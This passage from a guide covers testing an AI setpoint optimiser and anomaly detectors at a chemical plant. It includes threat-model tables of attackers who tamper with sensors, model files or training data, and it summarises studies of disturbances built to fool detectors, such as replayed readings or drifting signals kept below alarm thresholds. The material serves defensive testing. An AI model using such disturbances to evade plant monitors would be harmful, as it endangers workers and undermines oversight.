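The owner also has to set a limit on harmful recommendations, and the trip's design provides a starting point. Suppose the design allows the optimiser to cause one demand on the trip every 10 years. At 144 recommendations a day, the optimiser makes 52,560 a year. If it writes its own setpoints, the limit is therefore one harmful recommendation in about 526,000. This is cautious because it counts every harmful recommendation as a demand on the trip, although some would raise an alarm without reaching 2.1 bar.

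In advisory use, the operator may catch the mistake. If the operator misses one in 10, HSE's typical figure, the limit relaxes to one harmful recommendation a year, or one in 52,560 recommendations. That figure may be too optimistic here, because it describes an operator responding to a demand in a well-designed system, and automation bias may make the column's operator less reliable. If the operator accepts half of the harmful recommendations, the limit tightens to one in about 263,000. Testing for rates this low may take more hours than the owner can afford, and it is better to learn that before buying the optimiser.

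A failure rate makes little sense as a criterion for adversarial tests, because an attacker chooses when to attack. The criterion should be that the assumed attacker cannot cause any harmful recommendation, so one reproducible case is enough to fail the test.

All these limits lose their value if the owner chooses them after seeing the results. Suppose a test of 20,000 recommendations finds nine harmful ones. Someone points out that 1.8 bar was always a conservative alarm setting, and raising it to 1.85 bar leaves only two. Someone else suggests excluding water above 26°C, which removes both. Each argument may be reasonable, but together they fit the rule to the data, so the final count of zero is very little evidence that the next 20,000 recommendations will be safe.

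Test results can reasonably influence operating limits. *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, a case study by the testing company Advai on the UK government's website, describes stress-testing a model to find the points beyond which it is likely to fail, then using these to set its operating limits. An owner should not ignore such findings, but Advai warns that adversarial testing is not exhaustive. The revised limit is also only a hypothesis until the function has passed a new test on data that was not used to choose the limit.

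A dated, signed record makes unnoticed changes harder. Cuneo and colleagues list what each assurance requirement should state: the claim, the test method, the acceptance criterion, the population, the workload, the version and how to treat uncertainty. For the column, the population is the envelope, and the version includes the clamp settings as well as the model. Cuneo and colleagues also warn that an overall accuracy score can hide a small but unacceptable set of errors. An optimiser that is right 99.9% of the time could still produce 53 harmful recommendations a year, and they could all occur in August.

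### Writing the threat model

A threat model for an AI function should describe an attacker's access and knowledge separately, because they vary independently. A contractor in the yard can reach a sensor but may know nothing about the model, while a former employee of the supplier may know the model in detail but have no access to the plant.

| Attacker | Access | Knowledge | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
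| Contractor in the yard | Cooling-water thermometer | The weather and the production schedule | Shut the column down |
| Outsider with a stolen office account | Planning data that feeds the optimiser | How such optimisers work in general | Extort money |
| Process engineer at the plant | Optimiser settings, clamp and data for retraining | The envelope, the alarm limits and the operators' habits | Cause damage or hide a mistake |
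| Supplier's employee, or someone using the supplier's access | Model file, training data and updates | The whole model | Degrade the product at several plants |

The assumed attacker's access determines which tests are relevant, and their knowledge determines how much help the testers get, which can range from watching the optimiser's recommendations to working with a full copy of the model. Giving testers more knowledge than the assumed attacker has is usually prudent, because a model sold to many customers seldom stays secret and testers with a copy can search for attacks faster. They may, however, find attacks that only an expert could carry out, so the report of each finding should state the knowledge the attack required.

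Insiders and suppliers are the easiest attackers to leave out of a threat model. People dislike listing a colleague as a possible attacker, and a supplier who drafts the threat model may not think to include itself. In the invented plant, leaving out those two rows would remove every test of altered model files, training data and settings. The testers could then truthfully report no observed penetration, in the terminology of Allahbakhsh and colleagues, and a manager could easily assume that this result covered the omitted supplier account.

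A plant that follows IEC 61511 should already have a security risk assessment, because the 2016 edition added a requirement for one, as Kenexis explains. That assessment concerns vulnerabilities of the safety instrumented system, so it would cover an attack on the trip but need not consider an attacker who leaves the trip alone and misleads the optimiser.

### Linking every hazard to a test

IEC 61511 requires plants to record a hazard and risk assessment so that the relationships within it are clear and traceable. Marszal's practical test is whether engineers can do the later work from the report without calling the original team back together. An AI function needs the same record, extended to its tests. For the unsafe control action above, part of it might look like this:

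| Cause | Result that counts as failure | Test | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cooling-water reading freezes | A harmful recommendation, or the optimiser still running after 30 minutes | Behaviour validation with frozen readings | Process engineer |
| The feed mixture changes within the envelope | More harmful recommendations than the agreed rate | Behaviour validation across feeds and weather | Process engineer |
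| The contractor makes the thermometer read low | Any harmful recommendation | Adversarial test on a simulator | Security lead |
| Somebody replaces the model file | The altered model runs, or makes a harmful recommendation | Cybersecurity test of the storage, then an adversarial test with an altered copy | Security lead |
| Start-up begins with the optimiser on | Any recommendation during start-up | Check of the switch-off logic | Control engineer |
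| Deposits build up in the condenser | More harmful recommendations than the agreed rate | None yet | Nobody yet |

Such a table is worth keeping because it reveals gaps, like the one in the last row, that would be hard to spot in a pile of test reports. The owner can then close the gap, exclude the condition or openly accept the doubt. The table should also be readable from right to left, because a test that matches no hazard may be interesting but takes time needed for testing the condenser.

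### What standards and law require

No finished standard sets out how an owner should do this preparation for an AI optimiser. The closest document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that offers information but sets no requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it.

TR 5469 gives an example classification of AI by use. Levels A and B cover AI used inside a safety-related system or in its development. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, such as a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The column optimiser closely fits this description. Level D requires enough separation for the AI to have no effect on the safety function, so an independent trip alone does not put the optimiser in Level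 D.

India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). At level C, its classification table allows only offline learning, which takes place before the function goes into use. An optimiser that kept learning in use would therefore fall outside the scheme, which is sensible because its behaviour would move away from what the owner had tested. The report also describes how to derive acceptance criteria, moving from desirable properties to methods and then to thresholds. It suggests presenting the overall argument as an assurance case, which links a claim to its evidence and known doubts.

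A successor, TS 22440, is being developed. Part 1 will set requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to the project description in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 will give examples and, according to BSI, the British standards body, discuss in general terms how security threats can affect safety. The project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* lists Part 3 as a committee draft whose voting and comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so owners should not expect to rely on the complete series yet.

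In Britain, HSE calls the use of a learning system for direct process control "novel" and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks. The guidance seems to date from around 2000, because it describes parts of IEC 61508 as drafts, but HSE still publishes it. An owner who wants the optimiser to write its own setpoints should expect HSE to ask for this assessment.

In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI changed the two European Union laws that matter here, the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. Older guides may give 14 January, but IBF Solutions records that a correction later changed that date. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that this regulation replaces the AI Act as the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the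 European Commission must still add the detailed requirements for high-risk AI through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers can use harmonised standards under the AI Act to show compliance, once such standards exist.

The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The earlier date applies to AI in critical infrastructure, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* notes, so a water or power company may have less time to comply than a chemical plant.

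Whether the column optimiser falls under these duties depends largely on its intended purpose. According to a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system fulfils a safety function when its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. The recital excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as "performance optimisation". An optimiser sold only to save steam seems to fit that exclusion, but one whose supplier also advertises protection against overpressure may not. The owner should check the amended definition of a safety component before relying on the exclusion, because a recital does not replace a law's articles. The AI Act's original definition also covered parts whose failure endangers people or property. Exemption from the high-risk rules would not solve the engineering problem, because the optimiser could still double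 the demands on the trip.

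## Running behaviour validation, from recorded data to live operation

Once the operating envelope and the failure criterion are signed, the owner of the invented column can start testing. Behaviour validation usually moves through five stages: replay of recorded data, simulation, hardware-in-the-loop testing, shadow mode and supervised live use. Finding a mistake in a replay costs much less than finding it on the running column, so the owner should try to make the optimiser fail as early as possible.

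CISA and its partners recommend much the same order. Operators should start on infrastructure built for testing, where low-fidelity tests allow quick corrections. As the system matures, they can use more realistic equipment, including real hardware, that is still separate from production. They should test in production only after "sufficient" testing elsewhere. The agencies leave the owner to decide what is sufficient, so each stage needs a written condition for moving to the next. The agencies also suggest asking vendors what they tested and whether the results depend on particular operating systems or protocols.

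### What to measure

A count of harmful recommendations shows whether the optimiser failed, but not where or why. The owner also needs several other measurements, most of which apply at every stage.

| What to measure | How to test it on the column | A worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by operating mode | Count harmful recommendations separately for each combination of feed, water temperature and equipment state | All the errors fall in hot weather at high feed |
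| Response to missing, late or stale data | Remove, delay and freeze each reading in turn, then groups of readings that share a cable or power supply | The optimiser continues as if the reading were current |
| Timing | Measure the delay from sensor to operator's screen when the network is busiest | A recommendation relies on readings more than two minutes old |
| Stated confidence | Group recommendations by the confidence shown, then find the share that proved acceptable | Of 200 recommendations marked "95% confident", only 160 were acceptable |
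| Behaviour outside the envelope | Cross each limit in turn and start each excluded mode | The optimiser stays on, or switches off and on repeatedly near the limit |

In the confidence example, about 190 of the 200 recommendations should have been acceptable. An operator who trusted the model's stated confidence would have checked too few of them. The owner should also compare confidence with accuracy in each mode, because a model can be well calibrated over a whole year but overconfident in August.

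*Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021) separates quality that avoids risk from quality that improves performance. For a fault detector that looks for early signs of trouble, it counts missed abnormalities, a wrong location or severity, and late alerts as risks. An alert a few seconds before the event is of little use, so the plant has to decide in advance how early an alert must come. The *Guidelines* treats false alarms as a performance matter, and some are acceptable if checking them does not take up too much of the operators' time.

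Real abnormalities are rare, so the council expects testers to add simulated ones to the few on record. For the same reason, it understandably asks for as few misses as possible instead of a fixed miss rate. The owner should still set a maximum miss rate, because no tester can fail a detector under the council's rule.

Validation also needs an alarm budget, which is the number of false alarms operators can handle in a given time. CISA and its partners recommend comparing the number of false alarms with how often real events occur. If a pump fails once a year and its detector raises one false alarm a week, operators will investigate 52 false alarms for each real failure, and they may well stop investigating before the pump fails.

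### Replaying recorded data

In a replay, testers feed old measurements from the historian to the optimiser in their original order and record what it would have recommended. Two years of records yield about 105,000 recommendations, and a computer can process the records far faster than the plant produced them. The testers can also alter the records, for example by holding the cooling-water reading constant on the morning of a hot day.

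The supplier must not have used the records for training. Testers should hold back whole weeks or months rather than readings picked at random, because two readings 10 minutes apart are almost identical, and a model trained on one is not properly tested by the other.

Replay cannot show how the column would have responded to the optimiser's recommendations. If the optimiser recommends more steam than the operator used that day, the next recorded pressure and every later measurement still reflect the operator's choice. The records also contain few dangerous conditions, because operators tried to avoid them.

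The optimiser can move to simulator testing once the testers have explained every harmful or surprising recommendation and the optimiser has responded to each data fault as planned. The testers should also list the parts of the operating envelope that the records do not cover, because the simulator will have to cover them.

### Changes of product or operating mode

Good replay results from one operating mode may not carry over to another. Islam and Carden studied this in *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), using the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control researchers have used as a benchmark for three decades. The plant makes two liquid products, and the experiment covered three modes: equal amounts of each, 90% of the first, and 90% of the second.

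Islam and Carden trained autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress and reconstruct normal readings, and treated badly reconstructed readings as anomalies. They trained one detector on pooled data from all three modes and three others on a single mode each.

The researchers then changed the product without signalling the change to the monitoring system. In the worst case, the pooled detector detected 2 of 9 changes, while the single-mode detectors detected all of them. The abstract describes this as a failure in 77.8% of scenarios, but the results present it as the lowest detection rate, not the average. The pooled detector also did somewhat worse on 28 ordinary types of fault, with an F1 score of 0.46 against 0.53 for the single-mode detectors. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of faults a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are real, so neither score is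 good.

The pooled detector failed because it had learned, correctly, that all three modes were normal, but had no information about which one the plant was supposed to be running. A single-mode detector avoids this problem only if somebody gives it the right product label. If the label arrives an hour late, the detector will raise alarms throughout a legitimate changeover. An owner should therefore test changeovers with late and wrong labels as well as correct ones.

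The alarm threshold would also need improving before anyone used it in a control room. Islam and Carden set it so that about 5% of normal readings exceed it. At one reading every three minutes, that is roughly 24 false alarms a day.

### Language models placed above diagnostic tools

Some AI functions combine several models. For example, a plant might add a language model to an existing fault detector to weigh the detector's diagnosis against other evidence and advise the operator. An experiment from October 2026 showed that good results for each model do not guarantee good results for the combined system.

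Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, gave seven language models a numerical summary of each of 150 Tennessee Eastman runs. Each model first chose unaided from six possible diagnoses, one of which was normal operation. It then received the same prompt again, to measure how often its answer changed when the input had not. Finally, it received the same evidence plus the diagnosis of a specialist model, a conventional statistical classifier trained on other runs. Kim fixed the procedure before this final evaluation.

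| Source of the diagnosis | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Language model alone (average of seven) | 64.67% |
| Language model given the specialist's diagnosis | 77.43% |
| Specialist alone | 83.33% |
| Perfect choice between the language model and the specialist | 92.76% |

The specialist's diagnosis helped the language models considerably, but the combination was still 5.9 percentage points worse than the specialist alone (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 12.0). The two sources often erred on different runs, so the combination could have done better, and the last row shows by how much.

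Most of the loss came from failing to use good advice. In 295 cases the specialist was right and the language model's unaided answer was wrong, and the final answer was still wrong in 140 of them. Bad advice did harm less often, making 15 of 99 correct answers wrong. When only the specialist was right, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the correction 97% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

Kim tried to fix this with better prompts. An instruction to weigh both sources, without automatically deferring to either, reduced the spoiled answers from 15 to 6 but raised the missed corrections from 140 to 161. When the prompt also included the model's own earlier diagnosis, no right answers were spoiled, but the missed corrections rose to 215. More reasoning effort improved the unaided diagnoses of four models by 5.2 points but did not clearly close the gap to the better source.

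These results come from a simulated plant, and Kim deliberately chose a specialist that made enough errors to study. The results on bearing vibration data were less clear. Of 22 comparisons, the combination was reliably worse than its better source in three, reliably better in one, and not clearly different in the other 18. Stronger models may do better, and one of the seven already matched the specialist.

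Still, any owner can make the same comparison. A supplier who reports only that a detector improved its language model from 65% to 77% has left out the most useful figure, the detector's own 83%. If the combination cannot beat the detector, the owner can show the detector's diagnosis directly to the operator and use the language model only to find the relevant page of the manual. CISA and its partners give firmer advice on safety, stating that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

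### Simulation and hardware-in-the-loop testing

A simulator calculates how the column would respond, so the optimiser's setpoints can now take effect. Testers can combine the highest feed rate with the warmest water, a combination missing from the plant's records. They can also run the optimiser for simulated weeks to see whether a series of small increases, each within the clamp, raises the pressure above 1.8 bar.

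The optimiser is ready for the next stage when it meets the failure criterion across the whole envelope, including conditions that replay did not cover, and withdraws at every limit. This judgement depends on how closely the simulator matches the column, which the testers have to establish separately.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real controllers to the simulated column. It is good at finding faults in the connections between parts that work well separately. For example, the optimiser might send a steam flow in tonnes per hour to a controller that reads kilograms, or the controller might hold the last setpoint indefinitely after the optimiser's server has stopped. Testers can stop the server, unplug the network or load it with traffic, which they would not want to do on a running plant.

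This is also the place to test what CISA and its partners call safety impacts, such as latency and whether old and new equipment can work together. The agencies note that virtual controllers (software copies) can speed up testing when physical effects do not need modelling. But neither physical nor virtual controllers make the simulated column more realistic, and the tests still do not include the operator.

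Before the optimiser may write to a live controller, the clamp must hold in every test and the fallback must take over within a stated time. Shadow mode can start while this work continues, because nothing uses the optimiser's output. It requires only that the data connection cannot disturb the plant. CISA and its partners prefer designs that push data out of the OT network without giving the AI system standing access into it, and this suits shadow mode well.

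### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the function runs on live data, and the plant records its outputs but does not use them. The optimiser must handle real delays, sensors that technicians unplug for calibration, and whatever feed arrives that week. Many of these problems do not appear in their original form in the historian, because people or software have already filled the gaps in the data.

The operators should not see the recommendations, because some would start to follow them and the plant would move to advisory use without anyone deciding on it. Hiding the recommendations also lets the owner compare the optimiser fairly with an unaided operator. An engineer should find out the reason for each large disagreement, which is not necessarily an error by the optimiser.

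Shadow mode, like replay, is limited because nobody applies the recommended setpoints. To decide whether a recommendation was harmful, an engineer has to calculate the pressure it would have produced under the true conditions. If the operator happened to choose nearly the same setpoint, the recorded pressure provides a direct check. Otherwise, the engineer has to rely on a model of the column.

At the invented plant, the optimiser ran in shadow mode for 60 days and made 8,640 recommendations, none of them harmful. The engineers divided the period into 40 operating episodes, stretches in which the feed, weather and equipment stayed much the same. Recommendations within an episode are so alike that 40 is a better estimate of the number of independent tests than 8,640.

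A 60-day period in shadow mode cannot include both January and August. The owner can extend shadow mode, restrict the next stage to the conditions that the 40 episodes covered, or return to shadow mode when the season changes. Passing the stage should require a minimum number of episodes in each important operating mode rather than a minimum number of days, which could all pass in steady weather with one feed.

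### How operators respond to wrong advice

Once operators see the recommendations, their behaviour is part of the function's performance. Automation bias can lead people to accept wrong advice and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to overlook problems that a system fails to flag. On the column, an operator might miss a rising pressure because the optimiser has not reacted to it, or enter a steam setpoint that the pressure reading should have ruled out.

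*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) reports an experiment in which online participants supervised drones that explained their decisions. Participants understood 62.5% of the mission's status correctly when the drone's decision was right, but only 23% when it was wrong. Five experts also accepted a wrong action and believed that a person was in the scene when nobody was. The researchers concluded that the explanations had made automation bias worse. Part of the difference in understanding may come from the scenarios, since a scene that confuses a drone may also confuse a person.

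Evidence of automation bias is weaker for people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used domain experts on realistic tasks, and similar studies that did find it found much less of it. Many of the other studies paid online workers to judge matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

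Plant operators know their process and have a stake in it, so they may do better than the drone participants. But after seeing thousands of good recommendations, they also have a sensible reason to stop checking. Published research cannot settle how these two factors balance at a particular plant, so the owner has to run a trial. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study in pathology, describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed.

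*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a control-room experiment in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Participants were divided into two groups. Both had written procedures for each alarm, but only one had an AI panel that suggested the cause and the remedy. This design is useful for tests with operators because the unaided group lets testers separate the effect of the AI's advice from mistakes people would have made anyway.

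For the column, a trial could run as follows:

1. The testers choose errors that earlier stages have shown to be plausible, such as a recommendation based on a frozen thermometer. They leave evidence of each error somewhere on the operator's screens, because otherwise they would be testing luck.
2. They mix the errors with correct recommendations on a training simulator, never on the live column. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, 20 errors require 400 decisions. That would take almost 67 hours at the normal pace, so the simulator has to run faster than real time.
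3. They give a second group of operators the same situations without recommendations.
4. They include night shifts and busy periods.
5. They tell the operators that some recommendations will be wrong, but not which, and the owner promises not to use the results for discipline. They also count the correct recommendations that operators reject, since an operator who refuses everything would otherwise score perfectly.

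In such a trial at the invented plant, operators accepted 6 of the 20 staged wrong recommendations, or 30%, which is three times the error rate that HSE typically assumes. If the same rate held in advisory use, the limit on harmful recommendations would tighten from one in 52,560 to about one in 158,000, although 20 cases give only a rough estimate.

Some causes may be easy to fix. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. If the optimiser's screen needs one click to accept a recommendation and a typed reason to reject it, the owner should change that first. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a second sensor or their own senses. They also suggest giving operators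 clear explanations of the output. Given the drone results, the owner should test whether a screen with explanations helps.

### Rehearsing the switch to manual control

For the invented column, the fallback is for an operator to choose the steam setpoint unaided. That worked before the optimiser was installed, but it may work less well after two years of operators rarely doing it. CISA and its partners ask owners to add the AI system's new failure states, and the ways to bypass or replace it, to existing safety and incident procedures.

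The rehearsal starts on the training simulator. The testers switch the optimiser off without warning and time how long the operator takes to notice, choose a safe setpoint and steady the column. They should also do this in difficult conditions, with the pressure already close to 1.8 bar, because the optimiser is most likely to need switching off when something has gone wrong. The operator has to finish before the column reaches an alarm limit. If pressure could reach its limit in 15 minutes and the slowest shift needs 20, the fallback does not work.

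A shorter rehearsal on the live column, in calm conditions, checks that the real switch works and that the steam flow does not jump during the handover. The owner should repeat both rehearsals at fixed intervals. New operators need them most, since some will never have run the column without the optimiser.

An automatic fallback needs testing as well. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), a learned controller runs the heating network of a research factory in Germany. If the temperature in a storage tank leaves the range of 45°C to 85°C during production, conventional rules take over until it is back in range. The fallback keeps the building supplied, but it could also hide a learned controller that repeatedly drives the tank out of range. An owner who copies the design should log every takeover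 and, after a set number, keep the learned controller off until an engineer has examined it.

### Supervised live use

In supervised live use, the optimiser's recommendations reach the real column for the first time, with an operator confirming each one. The owner can now compare the column's response with the predictions and see whether operators follow, adjust or ignore the advice. It makes sense to begin on weekday mornings with an engineer present and a tighter clamp, then widen the conditions gradually.

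The results will look better than the optimiser's own performance, because the operator rejects some of its mistakes. Plant staff should therefore log rejected recommendations and judge them by the same failure criterion. Any later autonomous trial should start with the same restrictions, because no operator will be checking each setpoint.

Before the owner considers that trial, supervised use should have covered the important operating modes without the system making a harmful recommendation, even one that operators rejected. The operators' reasons for rejecting advice should also have been addressed. An operator who keeps rejecting recommendations for more steam on humid afternoons may know something about the condenser that no sensor measures.

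### How ENEOS Materials staged learned control

The distillation column at ENEOS Materials is the best-documented example of a system that went through most of these stages. Its operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The project began in August 2020, when the business still belonged to JSR. The controller first ran the column by itself for an extended period in January 2022, after about 17 months of preparation.

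According to Yokogawa (2022), the controller learned on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then checked it against past operating data to see whether it was stable and how it handled periods when problems had occurred. They repeated the check with real-time data and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. Control Global adds that operators reviewed its recommendations for six months and entered the accepted ones by hand. The controller moved the valves itself only after this review, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks active. It ran for 35 days (840 hours) without a manual takeover or off-specification product.

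The operators were less relaxed than these figures suggest. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. It is a good sign that they were watching closely. But an operator who is worried about a column should not have to ask permission to switch the AI off, and the written procedure should include the right to do so.

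Over the following year, the controller handled outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C and used about 40% less steam than manual control. It has now run for more than four years. This is evidence that learned control can keep working through changes of season and feedstock, although Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article.

The accounts also disagree on whether the same control model stayed in use after the maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement listed as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after modifications made during the shutdown. Its later account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown. If the later account is right, the 35 days and the year that followed tested different models. A plant relying on its own operating record should note which version was running on each day.

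Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes a similar approach at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated agents using the same algorithm now control acid gas removal. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them, connected them to the plant's existing safety functions and introduced them in three phases.

A controller introduced in careful stages may still not be useful. At the German research factory, Lademann and colleagues report that learned control outperformed the conventional rules in simulation on both cost and heat supply. Over three days of live operation, however, it fell short of the target temperature by 3.5 degrees, compared with 1.1 for the rules, and cost slightly more per kilowatt-hour (8.6 cents against 8.3). The trial was short, and the two controllers started from different conditions. The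 learned controller ran stably throughout, so a check of stability alone would have passed it. The owner of the column should therefore compare the optimiser with unaided operators under similar feed and weather, for instance by alternating weeks, before crediting it with any saving.

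## How far results from a simulator hold at the plant

Testers cannot responsibly push the running column close to the trip pressure to see how the hypothetical optimiser behaves there. Instead, they create most of the harmful conditions on a simulator, on spare equipment or in copies of recorded data. The owner then has to judge how far their findings apply to the column.

### Security tests that disturbed live equipment

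Even a routine check can disturb a plant. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a guide from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, gives three examples. In two of them, testers ran a ping sweep, which sends every device on a network a request to reply. During one sweep, a robotic arm on standby swung through 180 degrees, and the person in the room happened to be out of its reach. Another sweep froze a system controlling chip production and destroyed $50,000 worth of wafers. In the third example, consultants testing a gas utility's office network strayed into a part connected to the control system. The control system locked up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

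Operators may not notice the damage. Control Global's *Are the Good Guys as Dangerous as the Bad Guys* describes a new scanning tool that stopped the real-time functions of several hundred relays in electricity substations. The relays' slower link to the control room kept working, so operators there were unaware of the problem. Staff had to take each relay out of service and restart it.

In *Risk-Based Safety Scoping of Adversary-Centric Security Testing on Operational Technology*, Staves, Gouglidis and colleagues (2024) measured how network traffic affected a real controller and operator panel connected to a virtual water tank. The controller began to respond slowly at about 400 small data packets a second, long before it lost any. The panel lost almost all packets at 1,000 a second without slowing down first. In their earlier tests, most security tools did not cause a severe loss of service,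 so testing on a live network is possible if someone has first tried the tools on the same devices elsewhere. But a small testbed cannot reproduce the interactions between large groups of devices. Duggan advises testers to scan a duplicate system where they can, and to have people present who can run the real process by hand.

Results from a simulated process need more scrutiny than results from a duplicate controller, because the duplicate is the same product as the original, while the simulation is only a model of the real process.

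### Eleven detectors on a simulator and a real plant

In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States used the same tests to compare 11 anomaly detectors on a simulated plant and a real one. The simulated plant was the Tennessee Eastman chemical process described earlier, which has 53 signals. The real one was a test facility that circulates liquid sodium and has 143 signals.

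Blakely altered copies of records from the sodium facility's normal operation, without attacking the facility itself, and checked whether detectors trained on the unaltered records flagged the altered samples. The nine types of alteration, called disturbances, came from an STPA of the facility, and each imitates a kind of attack. The same code generated the disturbances for both processes and scaled them to each instrument's range. The simulator lacks the equipment for two of them, so the comparison covers seven.

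Each disturbance came in four severity tiers, which Blakely tied to what the attacker knows.

| Tier | Assumed attacker | Typical disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knows the range of readings the plant normally shows | Resembles normal variation |
| 2 | Knows how the process works and how its signals affect each other | Often far from normal operation, but within the permitted range |
| 3 | Has the same knowledge and is willing to go to the limits | Mostly close to the limits |
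| 4 | Knows nothing about the plant | Can go past the limits |

The main results are for tier 2, where a simple limit alarm has nothing to react to. Limit alarms did little better at the higher tiers. Even at tier 4, they flagged a median of only 11% of the disturbed samples, though they raised no false alarms.

Blakely capped the false-positive rate before seeing any results, because any detector can catch more disturbances if more false alarms are allowed. At most 0.1% of normal samples could exceed a detector's threshold. The table gives the share of disturbed samples that the best detector in each family flagged under this limit, on the simulator and at the plant. Classical detectors use established statistical methods, and neural detectors use neural networks. Detectors in the dependency and causal families learn how signals depend on or influence each other.

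| Disturbance | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial oscillation in a flow | 100% → 6% | 34% → 1% | 84% → 0% | 100% → 4% |
| Setpoint changes that resemble an operator's | 100% → 100% | 1% → 12% | 1% → 2% | 100% → 65% |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 100% → 100% | 90% → 1% | 95% → 2% | 100% → 100% |
| Linked signals shifted together so that they still agree | 100% → 100% | 41% → 2% | 100% → 2% | 83% → 9% |
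| Readings that become noisier and less precise | 100% → 100% | 79% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 7% |
| Old readings replayed in place of live ones | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 100% → 100% | 100% → 10% | 100% → 2% | 100% → 17% |

In 20 of the table's 28 comparisons, the best detector flagged more than half of the disturbed samples on the simulator. At the plant, 12 of those 20 results fell to 17% or less. The other eight results were poor on the simulator, and none exceeded 12% at the plant. In this experiment, poor simulator results predicted plant performance much more reliably than good ones did.

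The classical detectors held up well on every disturbance except the flow oscillation. An owner should expect a little less from any single classical detector, because the table gives the best result of the four for each disturbance. Some causal results varied considerably with the random starting point of training.

### What happened to the order of the detectors

The order of the detectors carried over better than their detection rates. At the 0.1% false-positive rate, the rank correlation between the two processes was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But about 22% of detector pairs were ranked in opposite orders. Blakely claims a positive association but not a statistically significant one, because its significance depends on how the results are combined. Such agreement would occur by chance about 2% of the time with all four tiers included, but 16% of the time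 with tier 2 alone.

The ranking of the detectors changed more between disturbances within the same process than between the two processes. It therefore makes sense to shortlist detectors separately for each hazard instead of looking for the best one overall.

One classical detector checks for changes in how fast readings move, so it cannot detect a constant offset, such as the one in the yard thermometer that always reads nine degrees low. It also gave a sensor stuck at an extreme value a slightly less suspicious score than a healthy one, because a stuck reading has no noise. Detectors that compare the values themselves caught that fault easily, but they might miss the invented plant's frozen 18°C reading, because 18°C is a normal temperature.

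### How far to trust these results

The most important limit for adversarial testing is that Blakely did not optimise the disturbances against the detectors. An attacker who could query a detector and stay just below its threshold would be harder to catch, so even the 100% results are little evidence that the detectors would catch that attacker.

The experiment also compared two different processes, a simulated chemical plant and a real sodium facility, so the drop may not be due to simulation alone. A simulator built for the owner's own column might predict that column's behaviour better, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

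Other limits could affect the figures in either direction:

- Almost all of the plant record (96.4% of its segments) was steady operation, with no start-ups or shutdowns. Blakely expects the neural detectors to do relatively better at plants that change mode often.
- Changes to valves and setpoints went into finished records, so no controller responded to them. This could make a disturbance easier or harder to detect.
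- Blakely tested the detectors on periods that they had already seen in training and set the thresholds on the same data. False alarms could therefore be more common on new data.
- Each detector had one configuration for both processes, and four of them saw only 20 to 30 signals.

### Ordinary faults in real distillation plants

Researchers had already found a similar gap for ordinary faults. Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, compared 30 detection methods, 26 of them based on deep learning, on data from two pilot-scale distillation processes at the Technical University of Munich. Average scores were far below those commonly reported for the Tennessee Eastman simulator. No method was consistently best, and the ranking changed with the process and the performance measure.

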